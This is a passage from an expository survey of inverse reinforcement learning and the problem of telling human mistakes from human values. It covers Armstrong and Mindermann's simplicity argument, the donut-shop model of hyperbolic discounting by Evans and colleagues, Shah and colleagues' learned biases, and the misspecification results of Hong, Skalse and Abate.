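Kokotajlo thought the mistake lay in the arguments for Conjecture 9. The intended decomposition could be enormously complex and still be the simplest way to generate the man's policy, because the policy itself is complex. The decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, but that doesn't make it more complex than the policy. Any program contains information that its output lacks, since other programs could have produced the same output, yet the output's complexity is by definition the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kokotajlo used the name "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis" for the possibility that the intended decomposition is this shortest program. He didn't believe it, but he thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given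 little reason to reject it.

Armstrong answered that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, so they didn't worry him much. He was more concerned about their close variants. One variant uses the indifferent pair when the smoker is in company and the greedy pair when he is alone, so that in company he cares about nothing, and alone he wants exactly what he does. Excluding this variant takes more information, and others would take its place. Armstrong expected that by the time an observer had excluded them all, she would have specified the right decomposition by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if his hypothesis is true, the intended decomposition is simpler than these variants too, so nobody has to exclude them one at a time.

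Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagreed most directly about the information on biases. Armstrong compared decompositions to compressed files. One file unpacks into only the man's policy. The other, the intended decomposition, also unpacks into a detailed account of how far he falls short of his own values in every situation. If that account is at least partly independent of the policy, the second file must be larger. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, because if the intended decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy, the account adds no length. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but he thought that someone should produce it, and he took the failure to find one as evidence against its existence.

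Kokotajlo is right that the comparison with files works only if the biases are not easy to compute from the policy, which is what the conjecture is supposed to establish. Disagreement about rationality is harder for him to dismiss. If Americans and Indians would decompose the same man's behavior differently, at most one of their decompositions can be the simplest. Even if one is, the people who preferred the other would have no reason to accept that they had been wrong about what counts as an error.

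Kokotajlo also gave an example where simplicity seems to reveal someone's real motives. A man professes to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously, and gives it to ineffective causes. A separate weakness could explain each of these facts, but a wish to look caring would explain them all much more simply, and many people would believe it. Caplan reasons the same way about drinkers. But the observer here is comparing two ordinary accounts of a person who pursues his goals more or less sensibly. If she also admitted the greedy pair, she would have to consider that he simply wants to do whatever he does, and she could not rely on intuition to judge which program is shortest.

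### Does the comparison with physics hold?

One commenter answered that prediction doesn't require a decomposition. Physicists who only want to predict what will happen can use any pair that generates the right history. Likewise, an observer who only wants to predict when the smoker will light up doesn't have to separate the smoker's reward function from his planner, but someone who wants to help him does.

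Kokotajlo replied that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the initial conditions are an empty void and the law contains the history, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, which implies that posting the codes would have been harmless. Physicists therefore also need the right decomposition into laws and initial conditions.

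Another commenter gave a better reason to treat the cases differently. A physical law takes the state of the world at one moment and yields its state at the next, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of examples of the same law at work. The observer sees only one example of the smoker's planner at work, the policy that results from his actual values. A physicist who has guessed a law can test it on new inputs, but watching the smoker, however long, doesn't provide a comparable test. So the argument against simplicity can succeed for people without also undermining the use of simplicity in physics. This answers Kokotajlo's charge that the argument proves too much, but it doesn't prove Conjecture 9.

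Kokotajlo raised a similar complaint about reversed signs. One can reverse parts of any theory so that the changes cancel out, and the result is almost as simple as the original. He argued that if this were a problem, it would be a problem everywhere. In physics, though, both versions make the same predictions, so a physicist can use whichever is more convenient. The two versions of the smoker's values imply opposite ways of treating the smoker, so the objection doesn't undermine the result about reversed signs. That result also holds if the intended decomposition is the simplest one, since its reversal would be nearly as simple.

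These disputes stem from a disagreement about what the observer is looking for. Armstrong regards the division into planner and reward function as a stance people adopt toward an agent, not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo was less sure. A commenter said he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they do. If he is right, the shortest program for the smoker's behavior may not contain a planner and a reward function, and finding it would not reveal the smoker's values.

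### Other measures of simplicity

Kokotajlo suspected that a speed prior, which penalizes slow programs as well as long ones, would suit a finite mind better. Such a prior seems likely to penalize the greedy pair, because to choose among five actions, the greedy planner has to score each one, and each score requires a separate run of the man's policy.

In Appendix A of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the logarithm of the running time. The indifferent pair still counts as simple under both, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes about as long as the policy alone. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the same result requires assuming that a planner can read the code of a reward function. The planner can then detect that the code only checks whether an action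 matches the policy, and run the policy once. The paper only sketches this proof. A counterpart to Kokotajlo's hypothesis is that the intended decomposition might be the best one once speed counts.

Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two components to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures such as the one that treats the smoker differently in company and alone.

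A more promising approach requires the reward function to be much simpler than the behavior it explains, where complexity includes the amount of computation as well as the length of the program. The goal of winning at chess is short to describe, but playing well enough to win takes a great deal of computation. The reward function in the greedy pair fails this test because it is about as complex as the policy. However, the approach works by looking for a goal that the agent pursues unusually well, so it is better suited to a chess champion than to someone who may be failing at what he cares about most.

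### Later formal work

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the planner first, as most recent work on identifiability does. They determine how much ambiguity remains in the reward function under each of the planners that researchers most often assume. They also give exact conditions for how far a person's behavior may depart from such a planner before the inferred reward function becomes faulty. The results don't establish which planner an observer should assume. Conjecture 9 appears to remain unproved.

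The conjecture also limits the remedy proposed by Armstrong and Mindermann, who hope that a few simple normative assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. If a short assumption could turn the smoker's policy into the intended decomposition, then the shortest program for his policy, followed by that assumption, would be a short program for the intended decomposition, and the conjecture would be false. So if the conjecture is true, a short assumption can't work from his behavior alone and would need other information, such as how his brain arrives at his choices.

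## A walk past the donut shop: writing the bias into the model

A designer who can't derive a person's planner from behavior can still write one by hand. She can include mistakes that psychologists have documented and then ask which values best explain what the person did. Evans and colleagues made the founding attempt at this in 2016, a year before Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. They modeled someone who may be ignorant of the facts and inconsistent over time, and tried the model on people walking to lunch.

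### Alice and Beth go to lunch

Alice and Beth walk around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe, but turns off near D2 and eats there. This is a poor plan whichever food she prefers. If she wanted the cafe meal, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, D1 was closer. Beth starts from the same place and reaches the cafe by a longer route that keeps her away from D2.

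Evans and colleagues explain both walks by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. They multiply the value of a reward that is *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how strongly the person discounts. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches and takes the $100.

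The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Leaving out D1 for the moment, suppose *k* = 1, a donut is worth 10 to Alice, and a cafe meal is worth 16.

| Where Alice is | Donut | Cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut and 5 from the cafe | 10/4 = 2.5 | 16/6 = 2.67 |
| One step later | 10/3 = 3.33 | 16/5 = 3.2 |
| At the donut store | 10/1 = 10 | 16/3 = 5.33 |

Alice sets out for the cafe and stops for the donut. She starts to prefer the donut after the first step, but an observer can't tell until she reaches the store, because both places lie in the same direction up to that point. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, can't produce this reversal. The meal always comes two steps after the donut, so with a factor of 0.9 the ratio of their values stays at 16 × 0.81 = 12.96 to 10, however far away Alice is.

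Alice and Beth discount in the same way, but they expect different things of themselves. Alice is naive, meaning she plans as if she will still rank the options at the donut store as she does at the start. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts what she will do there. Suppose the cafe meal is worth 20 to Beth and the longer route takes six steps. At the donut store, the meal would score 20/3, or about 6.67, and the donut would score 10, so she knows that the short route would end with a donut, which is worth 2.5 to her now. The longer route scores 20/7, or about 2.86, so she takes it. If the meal were worth only 16, the longer route would score about 2.29, and she would deliberately go for the donut. If the meal were worth more than 30, she could take the short route and trust herself to walk past the donut store.

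Both walkers are also noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(*α*EU), where EU is the action's expected utility after discounting and *α* controls the noise. When *α* is 0, the walker chooses at random, and as *α* grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If Alice made a single choice at the start, with the cafe scoring 2.67 and the alternative 2.5, she would choose the cafe about 84% of the time at an *α* of 10. A negative *α* would produce the perverse planner, which Evans and colleagues exclude without argument by considering only values from 0 upward.

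### Inferring the whole agent at once

An observer who sees only the walks has to work backwards. In the model, a complete description of a walker, *θ*, has five parts: her beliefs about which places are open, her utility for each restaurant, her type, *k* and *α*. Her type is whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. In the terms used for the smoker, the utilities are the reward function and everything else belongs to the planner. Evans and colleagues then apply Bayes' rule:

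P(*θ* | walk) ∝ P(walk | *θ*) P(*θ*).

They give each part a uniform prior over a limited range, divide the continuous ranges into a grid of values, and have a computer go through the combinations. The computer weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed walk.

If the observer assumes that Alice knew all the facts, the two main explanations for her walk are that she chooses very noisily or that she is naive. If she is naive, a meal at the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. In the simplified example, with a donut worth 10, the meal has to be worth between 15 and 30.

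Beth's walk becomes more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew. She might have been avoiding temptation, or she might have been heading for noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the door locked. The model includes both possibilities and the dependence between what she believed and how much she likes noodles. The walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it gives no information about how much she likes them if she didn't believe it.

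In three walks, one person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's longer route to the cafe. Given these walks, the model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the person preferring the cafe. A model that allows noise but no inconsistency over time gives the opposite result from the same walks, and can account for the longer route only as random error.

A probability of 0.59 favors the conclusion only slightly, and it depends on the prior. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave high levels of noise a lower prior probability. As in the example with 64 planners, the conclusion depends on what the observer assumes about the planner. The family of planners is much more realistic here, but Evans and colleagues still chose it by hand. Later researchers have tried to learn the planner from data.

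### What the human judges thought

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check what they really value. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with human judges. They assumed that people are experts at working out one another's preferences in simple, familiar everyday situations.

In Experiment 1, 120 people in two groups rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations that the walker wanted variety or liked donuts or long walks. But they knew that the walker had all the facts, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. The experiment therefore shows how people explain a lapse once they believe that someone prefers the cafe, but not whether they would have inferred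 that preference from the lapse.

Experiment 2 gave the judges no information about what the walker knew or liked. They saw a single walk and wrote their own explanations, 31 judges for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and plain preferences now came out ahead of temptation. One judge suggested that Alice had not known about the closer donut store, and another that she might like the second store better. For Beth's walk, a judge proposed the trip to the closed noodle shop. The model's three highest-scoring explanations were the same as the judges' for both walks. Evans and colleagues attribute temptation's low score to the narrow range of utilities it requires, such as 15 to 30 in Alice's case.

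In Experiment 3, 50 judges saw the three walks by one person and decided which restaurant that person preferred. Twenty-seven of them (54%) chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers, 7 points is about one standard error. A 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%, so the result is compatible with an even split.

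The judges' split still counts against the simplest theory, that people assume someone values most whatever he chooses most often. If that were so, nearly all the judges should have picked the donut store. But the split gives little support to the claim that people generally recognize a preference for the cafe despite the donuts, because almost half of the judges did not. An algorithm that matched the judges perfectly would reproduce their disagreement.

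### Why the discount counts as a bias

The only thing observed in these cases was a path on a grid. The stop at D2 counts as an error because Evans and colleagues treat Alice's undiscounted utilities as her preferences and put *k* into her planner. With a meal worth 16 and a donut worth 10, her regret from stopping is 6.

Someone else could put the taste for the present into her reward function. On this division, Alice at the counter values a donut now at 10 and a meal two steps away at 5.33, so she takes what she values more and her regret is zero. The reward for each action is its discounted score, and the planner favors the action with the highest immediate reward. Both divisions give the same probabilities for every choice in every grid, so watching more walks can't show which is right. Measuring *k* in Alice's brain wouldn't help either, because both sides can agree that she discounts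 with *k* = 1 and still disagree about whether doing so is a mistake. The strong claim depends on this kind of disagreement.

The best argument for calling it a mistake is that Beth walks extra steps to keep herself from eating a donut, which suggests she sees her future choice as something to guard against. Her behavior shows that she ranks the cafe above the donut at the start, but not that this ranking should prevail over the one she would have at the counter, where she might well pay to undo the precaution. Giving priority to the earlier ranking is a normative assumption, although many people would find it attractive.

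Evans and colleagues' definition can conflict even with the earlier self's preference. Suppose the cafe meal were worth 14 instead of 16. Three steps from the donut store, Alice would score the meal at 14/6 = 2.33 and the donut at 2.5, and she would go on preferring the donut all the way to the counter. She would rank the meal higher only if she chose from more than four steps away. But because 14 is more than 10, the definition makes the meal her true preference, even though she prefers the donut throughout the walk. The undiscounted ranking is the one she would have if both options were very far in the future. An advocate can defend it as the view of someone unaffected by temptation, and an opponent can reply that lunch matters most to the person about to eat it.

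*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which the unpleasant steps come before the benefits. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan scores −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the purchase, which beats going home for 0. After the purchase, exercising scores −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate find more than one answer to whether the best policy would exercise or go home at this point.

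Skalse and Abate draw on an older proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. With any other kind, "better policy" is ambiguous until somebody decides which moment's ranking counts. They also prove that observing people who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward functions to identify the correct optimal policy. So even with the form of the planner fixed, the remaining ambiguity is more serious than the harmless one in the theorem about exponential discounters. They add that earlier work on hyperbolic discounting, including by Evans and colleagues, did not formally analyze how much a person's behavior reveals about their reward function.

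Researchers have recently drawn the line between preference and bias in the same place. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. They wrote 24 profiles that specified how much a model should care about its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They then used the models' choices to jointly infer these priorities and several ways the models fell short of them, such as discounting the future, planning only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and occasionally choosing at random. The joint approach predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and the inferred priorities broadly matched the profiles.

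The profiles provide a statement of the intended values to compare with the inferred ones, which Evans and colleagues lacked. But they cover only what the language models should care about, not when, so they don't determine whether discounting is a flaw. Abels and colleagues decided that it was. This would be hard to find out from the choices, because in their equations planning one step ahead gives exactly the same results as considering the whole future and giving zero weight to everything after the next step. A failure to look ahead can therefore look identical to a complete lack of concern for the future. Economists face the same question about people who save too little for retirement.

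The human judges can't settle the matter either, because they share a culture in which donuts are a temptation and vegetarian food is what a sensible person intends to eat. Suppose a man sets out for the donut store, passes the vegetarian cafe and goes in for a salad. The formula for hyperbolic discounting fits his walk just as well as Alice's, but people would probably say he came to his senses. If so, the judges are applying a view about which desires people should act on, and an algorithm that matches their judgments has that view built in. Evans and colleagues recognize the limits of this test, and they name developing alternatives to human judgments as one of two priorities for further work, along with more realistic applications.

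### When the mistake is a false belief

A person who walks to a closed noodle shop seems to have made a less controversial kind of mistake. He falsely believed the shop was open, and anyone can confirm that it's closed by trying the door. No similar fact could show that a discount rate is wrong. Ignorance is therefore the easier case, and a friend can usually help just by telling him that the shop is closed.

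Alice is ignorant as well as inconsistent, because she wrongly predicts that she will walk past the donut store. If a friend warned her, she might start to plan like Beth without discounting any less. The warning would correct her false belief about what she will do, but whether anything else needs correcting again depends on how we answer the question about *k*.

Even with the noodle shop, the friend has to assume that the man would want to know. This is a weak assumption, since hardly anyone wants to walk to a locked door. Other cases require stronger ones. A woman may prefer not to learn the result of a genetic test, and telling her would then frustrate one of her values. People may also have good reasons for staying ignorant. Rawat and Rust describe work by Hoiles and colleagues on agents who must spend effort to get information and who decide how much attention is worthwhile. If looking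 up opening hours is tedious and the shop is nearly always open, a man who never checks may be planning well. His belief that the shop is open is false on the day it is closed, but he formed it without making a mistake.

It is also much easier to establish that the shop is closed than that the man thought it was open, because an observer has to infer his belief from the same walk that she uses to infer his taste in food. Rawat and Rust consider a world with 10 situations and 4 actions. A policy there consists of 30 independent probabilities, but by their count the rewards, the beliefs about what each action leads to and the discount factor come to 431 unknowns, so the policy can't determine them all.

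Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An observer who assumes this can't attribute the man's route to a mistake about the closed noodle shop, and would have to explain it by his tastes or his planning. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that even methods without an explicit model of the world rely on it implicitly.

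Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, they could infer from the directions of the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. This is convincing because winning is the point of tennis, and few people would suggest that the players were serving badly on purpose. We have no similar basis for assuming what a person wants from lunch. Rawat and Rust say that researchers have done relatively little work on how to tell whether suboptimal behavior comes from distorted beliefs or from an inability to optimize.

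### People who are still learning what they like

People also may not know their own tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries films of many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. They note that earlier models of imperfect people, including that of Evans and colleagues, treat a person's policy as fixed. Such a model would have to attribute her early choice of a romance to her preferences, a bias or noise, when she was still finding out what she liked.

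What an observer can learn about her depends on how she learns. Suppose first that her average regret per film shrinks toward zero, so that in the long run she does about as well as if she had known her tastes from the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then identify her favorite genre but can't generally recover the rest of her preferences. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally and have no reason to switch. A recommendation system based only on her favorite genre would be of little use when no thriller was available.

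The observer can do better by assuming that the viewer's estimates of her own tastes approach the truth and that her choices are noisily rational given those estimates. How often she picks each genre then reveals how much she likes it compared with the others, just as the smoker's skipped cigarettes did for smoking. Her early experiments distort these frequencies, but their influence fades as she learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning.

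Both versions assume that she had a fixed reward function and was discovering it. But the same viewing history also fits a woman who enjoyed romances at first and acquired a taste for thrillers by watching them, in which case her early choices were right for her at the time. The difference matters when designing the recommendation system. Showing her thrillers sooner helps her find what she likes if her taste is fixed, but it changes what she values if watching thrillers is what gives her the taste. In that case, her later satisfaction doesn't prove that she wanted them before.

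## Learning the biases from data

Evans and colleagues had to know about hyperbolic discounting before they could write it into their model. A designer who doesn't know which mistakes a person makes could instead have a computer learn them from the person's behavior. This is a natural reply to the whole problem because it seems to replace an assumption with data.

Learning biases from data is also attractive because a wrong guess about the bias can do harm. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Psychologists would call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A designer who had assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah,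 Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan imagine an assistant that acts on this inference and deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. They then test whether a computer can learn how someone plans.

### Walkers with known mistakes

Shah and colleagues used simulated people, so they knew what each one wanted. Each person moves around a 14 by 14 grid with walls. Seven squares have a reward or a penalty, and a step sometimes takes the person sideways instead of in the chosen direction.

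| Walker | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Maximizes expected reward | Takes the best route |
| Naive | Discounts hyperbolically without foreseeing its change of mind | Stops at a small reward on the way to a large one |
| Sophisticated | Discounts hyperbolically and foresees its change of mind | Takes a longer, riskier route around the small reward |
| Overconfident | Overestimates how likely the most probable result of a step is | Takes the shortest path past the penalties |
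| Underconfident | Underestimates the same probability | Makes a wide detour around the penalties |
| Myopic | Looks only a few steps ahead | Goes to a nearby reward and never notices the largest |

The naive and sophisticated walkers are versions of Alice and Beth from the donut-shop model. Each of the six walkers also has a noisy version, which makes twelve.

A mistake here is any departure from the plan that would maximize the reward the researchers wrote down. As with Alice, a different split between biases and values can fit the same path. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of landing the walker on a penalty of 20, for an expected loss of 2. The overconfident walker puts the chance at 5%, so it expects to lose only 1 and takes the step. A walker that knew the true odds but counted the penalty as only 10 would also expect to lose 1 and take the step, without making a mistake. We know which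 description is right only because the researchers wrote the program.

### A planner that a computer can adjust

A standard way to plan a route is to give every square a value and update the values repeatedly. Each update sets a square's value to the reward available there plus the discounted value of the best place the walker can expect to reach next. After enough rounds, the walker can move towards higher values. Shah and colleagues used a neural network that performs ten rounds of a similar calculation, but with adjustable numbers in place of some of the fixed rules. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and returns the probability of each move, and it can plan well or badly depending on its adjustable numbers.

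The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any of these numbers, or in the rewards, would affect the moves. If the observer knows the rewards, the computer can adjust the planner until it reproduces the walker's moves. If she knows the planner, the computer can adjust the rewards instead. If she knows neither, the computer can adjust both together, but then there must be some basis for choosing one decomposition over another.

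The first assumption is that a walker plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks. Even so, it does not rule out the sign-flipped reward, because a walker can seek out the lowest reward on every map.

They therefore added one of two further assumptions. Assumption 2a is that the walker is close to optimal. To apply it, they trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal walkers. They then used the trained network as the planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 policies from a biased walker, and adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The assumption affects the result only through this starting point.

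This starting point matters for someone like the smoker. A rational planner combined with a taste for cigarettes already predicts that he will smoke every day, so the computer would find little error to correct and would probably leave the planner unchanged. The method changes its initial model of a person only if his behavior is hard to explain as rational. If the smoker is acting out of weakness, he makes the same mistake every day, and behavior that consistent is easy to explain as a preference.

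Assumption 2b is that the observer knows what the walker wanted in some of the tasks. The computer learned the planner from 7,000 maps with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards on another 1,000. This excludes the flipped version, because on the maps with known rewards the walker usually goes towards high rewards, not away from them.

But somebody has to say what the person wanted in the training tasks. Suppose a student finishes each of three papers two days after the deadline. One annotator records that he wanted to finish on each deadline, so the computer learns that he finishes two days later than he wants. Another annotator thinks he doesn't care about deadlines and wanted to finish four days after them, so the computer learns that he finishes two days earlier than he wants. He then finishes a fourth paper five days late. The computer infers that he wanted to be three days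 late if it was trained on the first annotator's labels, and seven days late if it was trained on the second's. The student's behavior is the same in both cases, and the inferences differ because the annotators disagreed about his mistakes when they labeled the training data.

An observer could reduce the disagreement by choosing training tasks with an obvious goal, such as winning at chess. But she would then rely more on the first assumption, because a person's mistakes at chess may have little in common with his mistakes about smoking. Tasks with an agreed goal are often unlike those in which people need help finding out what someone values.

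### What the computer learned

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. The table averages their scores separately for the six walkers without noise and the six with noise.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, walker assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
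| Network, walker assumed noisily rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known (2b) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, started from optimal (2a) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, neither 2a nor 2b | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no bias learned | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner with either assumption beat both standard models. Without noise, however, learning the bias did almost no better than assuming the walker was optimal. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score by about nine points, even though the exact planner treated every biased walker as unbiased. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was much smaller than the loss from using an inexact planner.

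That conclusion depends on the walkers without noise. With noise, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones, earning only 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal walker. The comparison includes one exact planner, so it doesn't show how well an exact planner designed for noisy walkers would have done.

An observer could also do well on the test while ignoring the biases. As Shah and colleagues point out, an observer who assumes that the walker is optimal can still identify the best square if the walker eventually gets there. Going to that square and staying there is then nearly the best plan. But the observer could still misjudge how much the walker minded the penalties along the way, which a helper might need to know.

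Learning helped most with the noisy discounters. When the observer knew some of the rewards, she scored 98.5% for the naive walker and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when she assumed noisy rationality. When she started from an optimal planner instead, the scores were only 75.8% and 77.0%. So for the noisy counterparts of Alice and Beth, nearly all of the improvement depended on knowing the true rewards for 7,000 other tasks.

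Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted a walker's moves on new maps, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The version with neither 2a nor 2b predicted 72.4% of the optimal walker's moves, more than any other method, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned almost nothing. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the same walker's moves, yet earned 98.1% of the reward. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult.) A designer who chose the method that best predicted behavior would therefore have chosen one of the two that served the walker worst. This illustrates the weak claim that a model can predict behavior well, even in new environments, without having found the right values.

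Shah and colleagues expected better differentiable planners to make their approach more practical. The inexact planning may well have been a temporary problem. Even with a better planner, the approach would still need an assumption like 2a or 2b, because a network that can represent more ways of planning can also represent more wrong decompositions.

### When small errors stay small

Any model of how people choose will be imperfect, whether a designer writes it or a computer learns it, so in practice it matters how much the model's errors distort the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this distortion.

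The discouraging result applies to choices on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Suppose one of a driver's recorded turns is 12.31 degrees, and a model describes him almost perfectly but omits a slight tendency, given his actual values, to turn exactly 12.31 degrees. The tendency covers such a narrow range of angles that it adds almost no probability, so the model is still nearly right. But an observer who knew about the tendency could draw a very different conclusion about his values from the recorded turn. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of recorded actions and any permitted model error, however small, there is such a driver for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

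They consider this unlikely to happen in practice, because the construction places the driver's quirks at exactly the recorded actions. Their encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that the probabilities in both the true and the assumed model are strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. If *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, then

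expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model.

The average covers the situations the person actually gets into, and the model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With *c* = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the model error halves this limit. With *c* = 0.001 and a model error of 0.01, the limit is 20, which may be too large to be useful.

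The condition sounds natural, and Hong and colleagues report that many common biases satisfied it in their experiments, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Beth, the sophisticated walker in the donut-shop model, violates it too. She switches from the short route to the long one and back again as the value of the cafe meal rises from 16 to 20 and then above 30. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to her, although hers is one of the best-known models of human inconsistency.

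Hong and colleagues also tested their results in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, using simulated biases and data from real people. Small model errors did not lead to large reward errors. This is some evidence that the discouraging case is rare, at least in tasks with a goal as clear as landing safely.

### Which errors a model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors in the assumed planner are harmless given unlimited data. Misspecification means that the assumed link from values to behavior differs from the real one. Under the weaker of their two standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

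By the weaker standard, the noisily rational model still leads to the best policies if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often, even if the person's choices don't follow the exponential formula. By the stronger standard, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the person is.

For example, suppose a man values smoking at 2, chewing gum at 1.2 and doing neither at 0, and chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An observer who applies the exponential formula infers his values from the logarithms of these frequencies, which are about −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. She ranks the three options correctly. But the man values a coin flip between smoking and doing neither at 1, so he prefers the gum, while she would score the flip at about −1.15, slightly above the gum, and wrongly conclude that he prefers the flip.

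Even the weaker standard requires the person to choose the best action most often. If we interpret their behavior as weakness, the smoker chooses a worse action every day, and so does Alice each time she reaches the donut store. The theorem therefore covers many kinds of random error but not the systematic errors that make it hard to tell mistakes from values. The model that assumes a perfectly optimal person does even worse, since by the paper's definitions it tolerates no misspecification.

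None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments. In the earlier example, an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 couldn't tell whether the man's reward function included a loss of 2.7 units today and a gain of 3 tomorrow for leaving cigarettes in the house, because the two would cancel out. If the true factor is 0.8, tomorrow's 3 units are worth only 2.4 today, so he has a net loss of 0.3 units. If both amounts were ten times larger, the net loss would be 3 units, which could easily change his best choice. Skalse and Abate obtain a similar result for an observer who is wrong about the effects of actions.

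Under these theorems, any difference in the best policies counts as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate acknowledged this and expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give similar policies, but left the question for later work.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a measure of distance between reward functions. The measure removes differences that never affect how policies rank, including differences of scale, and then assigns a distance between 0 and 1. Two rewards that rank every policy in the same order have a distance of 0. Based on this measure, the paper concludes that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

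This does not contradict the encouraging theorem, because the two papers measure different things. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. If smoking is worth 1 in one reward function and 100 in another, and not smoking is worth 0 in both, they are far apart by this measure but agree about every choice. If smoking is worth 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other, they are close together but imply opposite choices. Skalse and Abate make this criticism. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that they leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

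A small model error therefore guarantees a small reward error, in the sense used by Hong and colleagues, when the data single out one reward function and the log-concavity condition holds. Without these conditions, a small model error can produce a large reward error, especially if the model is wrong about how the person weighs the future. How often this happens with real people is an empirical question that is difficult to answer without knowing what they really value.

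### Mistakes that reveal values

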